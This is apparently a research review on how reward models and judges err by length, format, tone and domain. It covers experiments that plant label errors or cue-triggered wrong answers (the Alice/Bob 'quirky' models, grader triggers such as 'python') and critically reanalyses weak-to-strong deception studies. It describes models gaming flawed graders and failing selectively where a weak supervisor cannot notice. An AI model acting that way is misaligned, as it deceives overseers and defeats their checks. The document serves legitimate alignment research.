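People prefer structured text. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from a dataset behind many open reward models. When only one of the two answers used a list or similar structure, people chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of test pairs for structure, but more than half the time for jargon and vagueness.

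RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, tests the effect of style by presenting right and wrong answers in plainer and more elaborate versions, which differ in length and formatting. *CodeScaler* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter reward model picked the right answer 85.5% of the time when the styles matched, 91.8% when the right answer was more elaborate, and 67.0% when the wrong answer was more elaborate. If the two mismatched cases were equally common, accuracy on them would average 79.4%, about 6 points below the matched case. This reward model therefore favors more elaborate answers, and that bias lowers its overall accuracy when styles differ.

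Chen and colleagues describe a case in which a judge mistook broad coverage for an answer. A user asked how to simulate an electric field when the orientation of the molecule is uncertain. The response ran to about 12,000 tokens on related software and gave only a few sentences to the orientation problem. The judge scored it 9.26 and a human expert scored it 5.87.

Complex language doesn't seem to hide errors in the same way. Hosking and colleagues prompted models to write in either simple or complex language. Crowdworkers marked factual errors in 5.1% of the simple answers and 4.4% of the complex ones, while the researchers found them in 25.0% and 18.6% when they checked carefully. Crowdworkers missed many errors in both styles, and the gap between the two counts was slightly larger for simple language.

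Truncation, a much cruder cue, can mark labels that are close to random. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), four people graded 48 model responses, 10 of which were cut off at the model's length limit. Agreement was 0.63 on the complete responses and 0.14 on the truncated ones, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Any model can detect a missing ending. But the sample is tiny, and low agreement suggests noisy labels rather than a shared mistake that a learner would copy.

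### Confident tone

Tone has a better documented effect on how people check work. Hosking and colleagues also prompted models to answer cautiously or assertively. Crowdworkers marked factual errors in 7.1% of cautious answers and only 2.2% of assertive ones, while the researchers found errors in 12.5% and 24.6%. The prompts changed more than tone, though, because cautious answers also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims to get wrong.

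In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) isolated tone by using explanations that differed only in words such as "might" and "definitely". Each of 800 people read one explanation of a moral judgement about an illustrated scenario and said whether the reasoning contained an error. An error was reported by 50.4% of people who read hedged wording, 47.0% who read neutral wording and 40.5% who read confident wording. In their statistical model, confident wording lowered the odds of reporting an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording.

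This effect is moderate, and it makes people accept more. Part of it may be leniency. People also reported errors in 15.5% of sound explanations, so a confident tone could make them less suspicious of all explanations without making them much worse at telling sound reasoning from flawed.

The kind of error mattered more than the tone. People caught 69.0% of contradictions and 66.3% of invented details but only 39.4% of omissions. The six models that Park and colleagues tested on the same explanations also did worst on omissions, catching 30 to 68%, compared with 70 to 94% of contradictions. Omissions were also the most common flaw in explanations that models wrote without any planted errors. A reader notices an omission only by working out what should have been there. Whether a supervisor catches one also depends heavily on the instructions it is given. A prompt that listed the kinds of error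 to look for raised one judge's detection of omissions from 31% to 79%, with false alarms unchanged at 20%.

### Subject domain

A model can exploit length, layout and tone on any task because they are mostly features of its answer. Domain is a feature of the request, so the model can use it to decide how to behave before writing anything.

Reward models and model judges differ widely in accuracy across domains. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, tested whether they could pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. These are some of the results, in percent:

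| Judge | Safety | Factual accuracy | Mathematics | Precise instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8 billion parameters) | 96.7 | 84.6 | 77.6 | 66.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1 | 75.5 | 89.8 | 61.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 89.5 | 82.7 | 74.9 | 41.9 |

A model trained against the Skywork reward model would get much better supervision on safety than on precise instructions, with a gap of 30 points. None of the length studies consistently found a gap nearly that large. But the pattern depends on the judge. Of these four subjects, mathematics was Gemini's best but the other two judges' third best. Newer judges will have different strengths and weaknesses.

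All 21 of the leading judges that Malik and colleagues list did worst on instructions such as answering without the letter "u", which a few lines of code can check perfectly. A developer who added such a checker would turn the least reliable domain into the most reliable one without changing the requests.

Judges' accuracy also varies a lot within a broad domain. On Chen and colleagues' two sets of research reports, judges averaged 65% and 45% accuracy. The second set kept the reports' original layout and included two languages, which may explain the difference. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that changing only the prompt and how the verdict was extracted raised GPT-4o's accuracy on pairs of long factual answers from 63% to 78%. A judge with access to external tools agreed with the correct labels more often than human annotators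 did.

The domain where reward models do best also depends on the measure. *Reward Auditor* (2025) tested whether reward models keep their preferences under small changes to the text, and found them more robust in mathematics than in open-ended chat. But the reward model in *CodeScaler* was more accurate on chat (80.6%) than on mathematics (75.0%) or code (73.6%).

Accuracy scores don't show whether a supervisor more often accepts wrong answers or rejects right ones. Automatic code graders make both kinds of error. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) explains that some faulty programs pass because the set of tests is limited, while some good ones fail because of formatting problems and untested corner cases. It describes symbolic checking of mathematical answers as less noisy.

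Whether a model judge errs towards accepting or rejecting answers seems to depend as much on the set-up as on the task. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested 60 combinations of model, prompt and rating scale at classifying answers as correct or incorrect. Accuracy stayed between 92.7% and 98.3%, but the leniency rate, which measures how far the judges lean towards acceptance, fell from 81.3% with the basic prompt to 52.4% with a long, detailed one, and two judge models differed by 23 points on average. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, by contrast, when the judge disagreed with the human majority, it had almost always rejected an answer that people accepted. A model that learned under one judge that wrong answers in a domain are accepted could therefore find that the next judge rejects them.

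### Answer format

Multiple-choice questions are easier to check than free text when the grader has a key, because the grader only has to compare one letter with it. A fixed set of options doesn't make an answer checkable if the supervisor doesn't know which one is right. The raters in the experiment by Wen and colleagues had no key and chose between just two answers. Even before any reinforcement learning, they were wrong more than 40% of the time, while random guessing would have been wrong 50% of the time.

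In one task, Chen and colleagues had judges read a long piece of reasoning and decide whether its final answer was correct. The judges averaged 55% accuracy without a reference answer and 82% with one. The format was the same in both conditions, so the 27-point difference comes entirely from what the judges knew.

Answer format could still identify the grader perfectly in a particular training set, for example if the developer grades every multiple-choice question against a key and sends every essay to a model judge. That correlation would come from how the developer assigned graders to tasks, and it could be far stronger than any in these studies of raters and judges. Whether format also predicts directional errors depends on what the essay judge gets wrong.

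## Experiments that plant errors in the labels

Studies of raters and judges show where supervisors make mistakes, but not what a model learns from those mistakes. Researchers can test this by deliberately putting errors in the labels. They then know which labels are wrong and which feature marks them, and they can change the pattern of errors while keeping the error rate fixed.

### Six patterns of error at one error rate

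An appendix by Burns and colleagues comes closest to directly testing whether a student can learn a supervisor's errors from a surface feature. For each of their language tasks, all of which are yes-or-no questions, they counted how many labels a real weak model got wrong. They then made five more sets of labels with the same number of errors by flipping some of the correct answers.

| Label set | Where the labels are wrong | What would let a student predict the wrong labels |
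|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | Wherever a small model errs | Something close to the small model's own judgement |
| Random | Anywhere | Nothing |
| Longest prompts | The items with the most characters | Length |
| Shortest prompts | The items with the fewest characters | Length |
| Least confident | Items on which the strong model, trained on correct labels, is least sure | The student's own uncertainty |
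| Confidently correct | Items that the same strong model gets right with most confidence | The student's own confidence |

The six sets were equally accurate, but the students trained on them varied widely in performance gap recovered (PGR). Students generally did better when the errors were harder to imitate.

Burns and colleagues also tracked how often students agreed with their labels during training on three datasets. When the errors came from a real weak model, students often moved towards the right answers at first and fitted the errors only later. When the errors were on the longest prompts, students fitted them much faster. When the errors were random flips, students often kept improving throughout training, because they learned from the signal in the labels without learning the errors.

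The longest-prompt pattern is more extreme than anything in the studies of human raters. If the weak model was right 70% of the time, every label on the longest 30% of prompts is wrong and every other label is right. A student that can do the task and measure length can fit all of these labels by reversing its answer on prompts above a certain length. An ideal learner would do this. Theory doesn't settle whether a real network would find such a rule, but the networks in this experiment found it quickly.

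A student that agrees with nearly all labels like these must fail selectively. Suppose the labels on 1,000 new questions are wrong for the 300 longest and right for the rest, and a student agrees with 950 of the labels. It must then be wrong on at least 250 of the 300 long questions and on at most 50 of the other 700.

Real supervisors rarely flip labels. Flipped labels reject right answers, whereas a rater who is too generous with long answers accepts wrong ones but still accepts right ones. A real bias as strong as the planted one might be even easier to learn, because "accept anything long" takes less computation than "work out the answer and reverse it". However, the biases that researchers have measured are much weaker.

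A model can also do well on easier problems and badly on harder ones when every label is correct. In another experiment, Burns and colleagues trained models only on easy chess puzzles with correct solutions. The models improved on puzzles somewhat harder than those they trained on, but did slightly worse on the hardest puzzles than before training. A model that fails on hard work may therefore have learned nothing about its supervisor's mistakes.

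### Errors that the student can reproduce exactly

The six label sets differ in several ways, so Burns and colleagues used a much simpler set-up to isolate ease of imitation. They trained only linear classifiers, using a mid-sized model's internal activations on a set of science questions. The weak supervisor used a limited number of the activations and the student used all of them, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's rule exactly by ignoring the activations the supervisor didn't use. The supervisor learned from 10,000 correct labels and then labelled 13,000 other questions.

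Students trained on those labels were hardly more accurate than their supervisors, and they agreed with their supervisors far more often than the supervisors were right. Burns and colleagues then replaced the labels with equally accurate ones whose errors were random. Students trained on the new labels became substantially more accurate than the labels themselves.

A third version combined the two kinds of error by adding random flips to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 activations. The students were about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips. They had averaged out the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

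Accuracy was equal in the first two versions, so the difference in the students comes from the structure of the errors. The systematic errors were those made by a linear rule that uses fewer activations, and they were not tied to length or any other readable cue. The experiment therefore supports the general principle but provides little evidence about surface features in particular.

### The supervisor's verdict in the prompt

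In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues added the weak model's verdict to every prompt, in a sentence such as "I think this is correct", and asked the student what it thought. The student could then imitate the weak model by reading one word, which was enough to match every label.

Average PGR fell to 0.002, from about 0.2 on the original tasks. With the confidence loss, a change to training that discourages copying, it fell to 0.046 from about 0.8. For a supervisor with 60% accuracy and a ceiling of 90%, those figures correspond to:

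| Training method | Student's accuracy on the original tasks | Student's accuracy with the verdict in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 66% | 60.1% |
| Confidence loss | 84% | 61.4% |

The margin on the 0.046 is 0.108, so the average gain from the confidence loss could be zero, although several individual tasks did improve.

A student that copies the verdict fails exactly where its supervisor fails, which is the purest form of selective failure. Burns and colleagues meant the added sentence to stand in for a future model that can easily predict what a human would say. But the student in this experiment didn't need to predict the verdict, because it was written in the prompt. The result shows how strongly training favours copying when copying is easy. It is equally consistent with a future model copying because it represents its supervisor well or because the prompt happens to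 reveal the verdict.

### Why larger students copied less

These results seem to conflict with the main experiments, in which larger students picked up fewer of a real weak model's mistakes. Larger students agreed less with their supervisor in language tasks, chess puzzles and chat preferences, and the decline was steepest on items the supervisor got wrong. This surprised Burns and colleagues, since a larger network has more capacity to fit any set of labels. They suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller ones, at least with limited data.

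The planted errors help explain this. A larger model can easily compute a rule such as "wrong when long", but a small model's mistakes follow no such rule. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. In its analysis, a student does not replicate errors that fall outside its main representations, however much it overfits. Greater size therefore protects a student only from errors that its representations do not easily express.

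The size trend may also be less general than it looks. *Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024) reports that, with plain training, agreement between student and supervisor hardly changed across model sizes (0.90 to 0.87). But that measure includes the items the supervisor got right, so it doesn't show how many mistakes the students copied.

### What the confidence loss does

The confidence loss rewards a student for sticking to its own judgement. Ordinary training compares the student's prediction with the weak label. The modified version compares it with a mixture:

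target = (1 − α) · weak label + α · student's own verdict

The student's current prediction is rounded to yes or no, with the cut-off chosen so that half of each batch counts as yes. The weight α on this rounded prediction starts at zero and rises over the first 20% of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. Suppose the weak model gives a 90% chance that an answer is correct, but the prediction of one of the largest students rounds to no. At the start of training, the target is 0.9. Once α reaches 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0, or about 0.23, and training pushes the student further towards no.

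With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. It made smaller students slightly worse. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, tried several changes to weak-to-strong training on 21 datasets. Only a version of the confidence loss showed possible signs of helping consistently.

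The method depends on the student's own verdicts still being accurate when α rises. If the student has already learned to reverse its answers on long prompts, its verdicts there are wrong and the loss would reinforce them. Errors that students learn quickly should therefore be the most dangerous. However, Burns and colleagues found that the confidence loss can help even when the errors are easy to imitate.

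Training a student on wrong labels also doesn't erase what it knows. Burns and colleagues trained strong models on weak labels, then fitted a linear probe to their activations using correct labels. The probe was right 78% of the time on average, compared with 72% for a probe on the models before this training and 82% for models fully trained on correct labels. Training on weak labels made the correct answers easier to read from the activations.

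### Errors tied to a name

Later studies train models to give wrong answers only when a particular cue is present. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built 12 sets of true-or-false questions in which every prompt names a character. The training label is correct if the name is Alice and follows a faulty rule if it is Bob. For example, Bob's labels count a sum as true only if its first digit is one too high, and place a city in the northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich. The researchers fine-tuned eight language models on each set, producing 96 "quirky" models.

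On most of the sets, the models learned to answer correctly in Alice's prompts and incorrectly in Bob's, but they kept the right answer internally in both cases. A linear probe on the final layer, trained on correct answers, separated true from false statements about equally well in Bob's prompts (0.862) and Alice's (0.867), where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These failures were fully selective, because the models could have done better on Bob's prompts.

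Mallen and colleagues describe how the same thing could happen by accident. If part of the code in a training set is poor and has security holes, a model may learn to write insecure code whenever a prompt resembles that part, without having to predict who will review the code.

"Bob" may not be just a surface feature. In four of the 12 sets, the prompt asks whether Bob thinks something is true, so repeating Bob's mistake can be a correct report of his beliefs. A model could learn to do this by matching the string "Bob" or by representing a person with odd opinions, and we couldn't tell which from its answers. String matching is more plausible in the arithmetic sets, which only attach the name to a sum.

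The cue was the same in every set, but the models barely learned some of the errors. They behaved almost the same for Bob and Alice on questions about regional capitals, where Bob picks the most populous city, and about book authors, where he checks only the first name. So even when a cue is easy to read, the model must also be able to learn the wrong answer that goes with it.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025), Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose replaced the two names with 16 paired with correct answers and 16 paired with Bob's errors. Their two models often learned to answer correctly before they learned to treat the two groups of names differently. In five combinations of model and dataset, performance on held-out data worsened before the models had learned the difference. Neither model learned it on questions about book authors. Burns and colleagues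 also saw models learn correct answers first when trained on a real weak model's labels, which suggests that stopping training early can prevent some cue-driven errors. Early stopping offers less protection when the errors follow a pattern such as the longest prompts, which students learned much faster.

The cue can be a category rather than a fixed list of words. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes four open models that were fine-tuned for Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark, to answer reading questions wrongly only when the prompt opened with a male first name, an afternoon or evening time, or a formal greeting. A category like "formal greeting" is closer than a single name to the features that separate real tasks, such as topic or genre.

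Rewards can teach the same kind of switch. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a model learned through rewards to tell allies a secret bit (a 0 or a 1) and to tell rivals the opposite, which it did in every test. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation recovered the secret perfectly from the final layer. A probe fitted only on conversations with allies scored near zero on conversations with rivals, because the true answer and the expected answer are always the same with allies. Researchers who fit a probe only where a model behaves well can therefore wrongly conclude that the model no longer represents the truth, when their probe is reading the wrong signal. Mallen and colleagues noticed the same ambiguity and found that probes on middle layers usually followed the truth, while those on later layers sometimes followed the model's output.

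### Errors planted in a grader

A planted error can also depend on what the model writes. In arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, a grader that passed any answer containing "python" ruined the models. When the trigger was "Certainly" instead, a small Qwen model still reached 64.3% accuracy, against 85.6% under a perfect grader. The model mostly opened with "Certainly" and then reasoned correctly, but it stopped improving because the grader was already giving it full marks.

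The damage depended largely on how often the model already produced the trigger and whether answers containing it tended to be right. Triggers that tended to appear in wrong answers caused collapse if they were common, but tended to disappear if they were rare. The same labeling flaw did not harm an instruction-tuned model that never wrote "python" during training.

Length had a very different effect here than in the label experiments. When the grader passed any answer within a certain length range, most models failed to exploit this, and the share of wrong answers that passed usually stayed below 30%. Models exploited it most when the range was wide or close to the usual length of their answers. A network can easily detect the length of a prompt, but these models mostly did not learn to control the length of their answers well enough to hit a target. This favours features of the request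 as cues for selective failure, since the model does not have to produce them.

Occasional accurate grading helped in the milder cases. When Egashira and colleagues used a perfect grader on one training step in ten, models trained with the "Certainly" type of flaw recovered most of their accuracy. In most cases they still produced the trigger, but alongside correct work. The "python" flaw still caused collapse at that rate, and they needed a perfect grader on every second step to prevent it.

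### Cues that distract without marking errors

All these designs reward the model for using the cue. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, studied cues that carry no information about correctness. For each of many school maths problems, they paired a right solution with a wrong one and altered one of the two at random. Depending on the experiment, the altered solution had extra punctuation, used a different tense, or matched the opinion of a character in the prompt.

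The researchers then tried to extract the model's own judgement of which solution was right, using either no labels or labels from the much easier task of comparing numbers. Performance fell for the most salient features, the strongest of which was the character's agreement. On political statements, most methods sorted claims by political leaning even when the prompt asked about factual accuracy. No method was reliable across the tests.

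This matters for the proposal to train models only on work that is easy to supervise, because labels from such work may not determine whether the model should follow the truth or some more prominent feature of the hard work. These tests mostly used methods that read out judgements from an existing model, so they don't show that ordinary training on easy tasks would fail in the same way.

### How closely real errors resemble planted ones

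Experiments with planted errors show that models can learn to fail only on inputs with a particular surface feature, such as a certain length, name or style of greeting. They cannot show that real labels contain errors this easy to predict from a surface feature, because the researchers chose where to put the errors. The best evidence these experiments offer on that question counts against the surface-feature explanation. At the same error rate, student models fitted a real weak model's errors more slowly than errors planted on long prompts.

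Real errors have some structure. Burns and colleagues found that their weak models' confidence was usually well calibrated, so low-confidence labels were more likely to be wrong. Keeping only the most confident labels helped when the weak model was about 60% accurate but stopped helping at around 70% to 80%. *Trust Functions* (2026) builds on the same idea and tries to learn when to trust a weak teacher. But a student could use the teacher's confidence as a cue only if it could infer that confidence from the question.

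*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies the wrong programs that a deployed set of code tests already accepts, rather than inserting new flaws. These errors persist and vary by task, depending on what each task's tests cover. A model might learn to exploit them task by task, without any general feature that marks weakly tested problems.

Real cues are also unreliable, whereas Bob's labels always follow his rule. Egashira and colleagues tested a trigger that works only some of the time. When answers containing "python" passed 80% of the time, training slowed greatly but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the models stopped exploiting the word and learned almost as well as with a perfect grader. This fits the simple account of rewards, since honest arithmetic eventually passed more often than the trick. On a task where honest work passes less than half the time, a trick that works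 50% of the time could still earn more reward.

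## The weak-to-strong deception experiments and their simpler readings

In *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) used a real weak model's labels instead of planted errors, and gave the student a second goal that conflicted with the first. The student then lost some performance on the first goal, and they asked whether the losses fell where the weak model would notice. They call it weak-to-strong deception if the losses fall on cases the weak model doesn't understand.

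### What the deception score counts

The first goal is harmlessness. Each item in the dataset is a user's request with two responses, and the model has to prefer the harmless one. Yang and colleagues followed the set-up of Burns and colleagues, using 4,000 items to train the weak model, 4,000 for it to label and 4,000 for testing.

Each student has three versions. The baseline student learns from the weak labels alone. In the helpfulness condition, the student also learns from 4,000 correctly labelled pairs in which the more helpful response wins. In the harm-reward condition, the student gets an extra reward for preferring the harmful response, but only on pairs where it already does so. A lost case is a test pair that the baseline student gets right and the student with a conflicting goal gets wrong.

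To sort the lost cases, Yang and colleagues used two other models: the weak supervisor, and a copy of the strong model trained on 4,000 correct labels, which serves as the ceiling. A model "knows" a pair if it gives the right response a confidence of at least 0.75. There are therefore four regions, depending on whether both models, neither, or only one of them knows the pair. Yang and colleagues argue that losses should appear first where neither model knows the answer, and last where the strong model knows it and the weak one doesn't, because the supervisor can't see mistakes there. The score measures how far this fails:

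deception score = lost cases that the strong model knows and the weak model doesn't ÷ all lost cases

If a student loses 50 cases and 20 of them are in that region, its score is 0.4. Yang and colleagues treat any score above zero as a sign of deception. But the score doesn't measure what the student represents about its supervisor, or whether it uses any such representation.

### Results

In the first experiments, Yang and colleagues trained reward models using four sizes of GPT-2 and two larger OPT models. Scores were around or above 0.2 in both conditions, and some exceeded 0.5, especially when the smallest GPT-2 was the supervisor. Scores rose as the student became stronger and fell as the supervisor became stronger. The pattern was the same when the researchers changed the threshold for counting a pair as known to 0.70, 0.80 or 0.85.

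These scores are based on few cases. Accuracy in the reward-model experiments stayed between about 86% and 99%, and one percentage point on 4,000 test pairs is only 40 pairs. Yang and colleagues also ran each experiment only once because of the cost, so we don't know how much the scores would vary between runs.

Reward-model students train on the weak model's probabilities, which reflect its confidence. Yang and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with SimPO and DPO, two methods that train a language model on preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. These students learn only which response the weak model preferred. The scores again rose with the gap in capability, including in tests with Llama 3 models of up to 70 billion parameters. A small test in which the first goal was honesty also gave positive scores. But weak-to-strong training itself worked less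 well in this setting. Under SimPO, students of the two smallest GPT-2 models performed worse than their supervisors.

Yang and colleagues then tried three remedies in the helpfulness condition. Training only on correct labels that the weak model gave with high confidence did not reduce the scores. Giving less weight to low-confidence labels had little effect. The third remedy was an intermediate model, which learned from the weak model and then supervised the strongest student. Every intermediate model they tried lowered the score, but none brought it near zero.

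Yang and colleagues interpret the results to mean that the student perceives the limits of what the weak model knows and sacrifices performance beyond them. In the reward-model experiments, the student could infer those limits from the probabilities, and in the preference experiments, perhaps from which labels were right and which were wrong. The filtered labels were all correct, so the student could not use errors to infer the limits there. They suggest that students might instead infer where the weak model is strong from how many examples it provides in each domain.

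### Cases near the line

A much simpler process could produce the same scores. If the conflicting goal pushes the student towards the harmful response by the same amount on every pair, the student's preference will flip only on pairs where it barely preferred the harmless response.

This is easiest to see in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p, where a uniform push is a subtraction. A push of −0.5 lowers a confidence of 0.55 to 0.43, which changes the student's choice, but it lowers 0.90 only to 0.85. It flips every pair with a confidence between 0.50 and 0.62 and leaves the rest correct.

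If a reward-model student reproduced its supervisor's probabilities exactly, this push could never flip a pair that counts as known to the weak model, since those pairs start at 0.75 or higher. Every lost case would therefore be unknown to the weak model, and the deception score would be the share of lost cases known to the ceiling model, which could be large.

The student may be quite unsure about cases the ceiling model classifies confidently, because the student learned from weak labels and the ceiling model from correct ones. Yang and colleagues overlook this difference when they expect losses to come last in this region, reasoning that a strong model should first give up cases it is unsure about. In their own case study, a user asks about ways to steal electricity from a utility company. The weak model gives the harmless response a confidence of 0.43, and the ceiling model gives it 0.99.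 The baseline student gives it 0.53, barely on the right side of 0.5, and adding the helpfulness data lowers this to 0.30. That is a shift of about −1 in log-odds, which would have left a pair at 0.80 on the right side.

Low margins can also explain why the scores rise with the capability gap. Suppose a conflict makes a student misjudge 100 pairs it would otherwise judge correctly, all of which count as unknown to its supervisor. If 40 of them count as known to the ceiling model, the score is 0.4. If a student trained from a better strong model misjudges the same 100 pairs, and 80 of them count as known to the better ceiling model, the score is 0.8, although both students made the same errors. A weaker supervisor similarly raises the score, because more pairs count as unknown to it.

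A student trained on its supervisor's probabilities represents the supervisor's uncertainty in a limited sense, because its output is an estimate of the supervisor's confidence. But where the student misbehaves need not depend on that estimate. If training pushes it toward misbehavior equally on every input, it has no rule for when to misbehave, whether based on a model of the supervisor or on a surface cue.

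### Hard labels and filtered labels

The low-margin explanation is less direct when students are trained only on which response the weak model preferred, because that label is the same whether the weak model was 55% or 95% confident. The student's margins can still follow the weak model's knowledge, though, if the weak model's mistakes cluster on similar pairs. Suppose it picks the right response on 60% of pairs about one kind of request and 95% about another. A student that fits these labels without distinguishing the wrong ones might end up about 60% confident on the first kind and 95% on the second. The same push of −0.5 lowers these to 48% and 92%, so the student's preference flips only on the first kind. SimPO doesn't match confidence to label frequencies this exactly, but inconsistent labels should still produce smaller margins than consistent ones.

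Filtering removes the inconsistent labels, so the explanation needs another source of low margins. The filter also provides one, because it removes from the student's harmlessness data every pair that the weak model doesn't know. The ceiling model was trained on such pairs and the student wasn't, so the student could well be less confident on them. I think this is plausible, but only as a conjecture, since Yang and colleagues report the student's own confidence for just one case, from the unfiltered experiment.

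The results of the other remedies also fit the low-margin explanation. The reweighted loss multiplies each label's influence by |2c − 1|, where c is the weak model's confidence, so a label at 0.55 counts one eighth as much as a label at 0.90. This weakens the training signal where the student's margins are likely to be small. An intermediate model replaces some of the weak model's poor labels with better ones, which should widen the margins. It would also help under Yang and colleagues' interpretation, because its knowledge covers some cases that the weak model's does not, so this result doesn't favour either explanation.

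### Where the harm reward lands

In the harm-reward condition, the extra reward applies only to training pairs on which the student currently prefers the harmful response. Some of these preferences are the student's own mistakes, but many will be copied from the weak model's wrong labels. In the preference experiments, the extra term for a copied wrong label is the same loss as the one for the label itself, at half the weight, so the label counts one and a half times as much as it would without the reward.

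Every pair that the weak model labels wrongly is, by definition, one it doesn't know. The harm reward therefore adds pressure mainly in the region where the deception score measures losses, without the student having to find that region. Yang and colleagues nearly make this point in explaining why they tested filtering only in the helpfulness condition. They expected a student trained on confident, correct labels to make few mistakes during training, so the harm reward would rarely apply.

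Wrong labels are also enough to explain a third set of results. Yang and colleagues looked for "spontaneous" deception by comparing the ceiling model with the baseline student, which has no conflicting goal. Most scores were well above zero, and they rose with the capability gap. But a student that simply copies wrong labels will also get cases wrong where the weak model lacks the knowledge. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate this from active deception, so they rely mainly on the experiments with two goals.

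### Comparing the score with the size of the region

As a model gets stronger, the region that only it knows grows, so more lost cases will fall there by chance. Yang and colleagues checked whether this explains the rising scores by comparing each score with the region's share of all test pairs. These are their figures for SimPO with the largest GPT-2 as supervisor, with the ratio of each score to the region's share in brackets.

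| Student | Region's share of test pairs | Score with helpfulness data | Score with harm reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-2.7B | 0.08 | 0.19 (2.4) | 0.10 (1.3) |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.12 | 0.27 (2.3) | 0.28 (2.3) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.17 | 0.40 (2.4) | 0.58 (3.4) |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the scores grow faster than the region, and that stronger models are probably more prone to deceive. The scores do grow faster in absolute terms, but with helpfulness data, the score and the region both slightly more than double from the weakest student to the strongest. For every student, a lost case was a little over twice as likely to be in the region as the region's size would suggest. On these figures, the region's growth can account for the whole increase in the score in the helpfulness condition.

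The ratio does rise in the harm-reward condition, from 1.3 to 3.4. This may be because a better student makes fewer mistakes of its own, so more of the harm reward falls on mistakes it copied from the weak model. Three students with one run each are too few to establish either this explanation or a growing tendency to deceive.

The comparison rules out an even spread of lost cases over the test pairs, which would give ratios close to 1, because five of the six ratios are above 2. Low margins would also give ratios above 1, however, because low-margin pairs are probably concentrated in the region. A fair comparison would therefore use the region's share of the pairs that the baseline student only just got right, rather than its share of all pairs.

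### Domain, length and format

The student could also have learned a surface cue. Yang and colleagues illustrate deception with an invented example in which the weak model knows that cocaine and heroin are illegal but is unsure about amphetamine. The student notices this and gives harmful advice about methamphetamine. It could behave the same way if it had learned that labels are unreliable for one group of drug names. Their suggestion about filtered data is even closer to a surface explanation, because a student that responds to how common a domain was in its harmlessness data needs to recognise the domain but doesn't need to represent a teacher.

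Such cues could easily be present. Liu and colleagues point out that weak teachers and the data they label often contain correlations with irrelevant factors, such as demographics or how the data was collected. Harmlessness data includes requests about many topics, from drugs to theft, and a small model may well judge some topics much better than others.

In the DPO experiments, a model's confidence depends on the total log-probability of each response, which tends to be lower for longer responses. Response length therefore affects which pairs a model is counted as knowing, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this may introduce a length bias. SimPO averages the log-probability over tokens instead and gives the same pattern, so this measurement bias can't be the whole explanation. Students may still use length as a cue under either method.

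Format is another possible explanation. In the electricity case, the harmful response is a numbered list of five methods, and the harmless one is a paragraph less than half as long. If the helpfulness data favours long, structured answers, training on it could shift the student towards the harmful response without changing how it handles harm. But this would explain the deception scores only if harmful responses in this format were more common among pairs that only the strong model knows, or if the student's margins were smaller on those pairs. Yang and colleagues don't report whether either is true.

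### A follow-up with a different score

Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, studied the question with newer models but changed the measure. Their weak model was a Llama with 3 billion parameters, and their student was a Llama with 8 billion. They trained each model either by fine-tuning on preferred responses or by reinforcement learning, which gives four combinations, and tested each on two safety datasets. Their "blind-spot deception" score is the share of the student's errors in which the student is confidently wrong (below 0.25 for the right response) while the weak model is unsure (between 0.25 and 0.75).

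This score excludes errors with small margins, but it does not rule out the low-margin explanation. The experiment has no conflicting goal and no baseline student, so an error is not necessarily a lost case. It also has no ceiling model to show that the student could have done better.

The scores ranged from 0.002 to 0.457. The highest came from a combination that used reinforcement learning for both models, but a different combination scored highest on the other dataset. Across the eight settings, the score rose with the variance of the student's confidence (rank correlation 0.93). Part of this correlation may come from how the score is defined, since a model whose confidence varies more tends to make more confident errors.

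A more basic difficulty is that the students were wrong about as often as guessing would be, on 47% to 56% of the 5,000 test pairs against 50% for chance. A student at that level isn't failing selectively, because it has no region outside the blind spot where it judges well. Osooli and colleagues describe their correlations as exploratory and say that the score identifies risky regions but doesn't prove strategic intent. The study therefore neither replicates nor refutes the results of Yang and colleagues.

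### The missing comparison

Yang and colleagues' data could distinguish these explanations better than their score does. They released their code and data, so other researchers could rerun the models and record, for each test pair, the baseline student's margin, the weak model's confidence, and surface features such as topic, length and list formatting.

The low-margin explanation can be tested on the pairs that the ceiling model knows and on which the baseline student's confidence is between 0.55 and 0.60. The weak model will know some of these pairs and not others. If a uniform push explains the results, the conflicting goal should flip both kinds equally often. If it flips a larger share of the pairs that the weak model doesn't know, something besides the margin affects which pairs flip.

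Testing whether the student follows surface features requires a separate check that holds the weak model's confidence fixed. Among pairs on which the weak model is, say, 60% confident, a student that follows topic or length will fail more often on some topics or lengths than on others. If the student accurately tracks what the weak model knows, its failure rates should be similar across topics and lengths, once the analysis also accounts for the student's margins. The helpfulness data could also make failure rates uneven, because it may influence the student more on some topics or formats regardless of what the weak model knows. A correlation between failures and a surface feature would therefore need a follow-up experiment that varies the feature and the weak model's knowledge independently.

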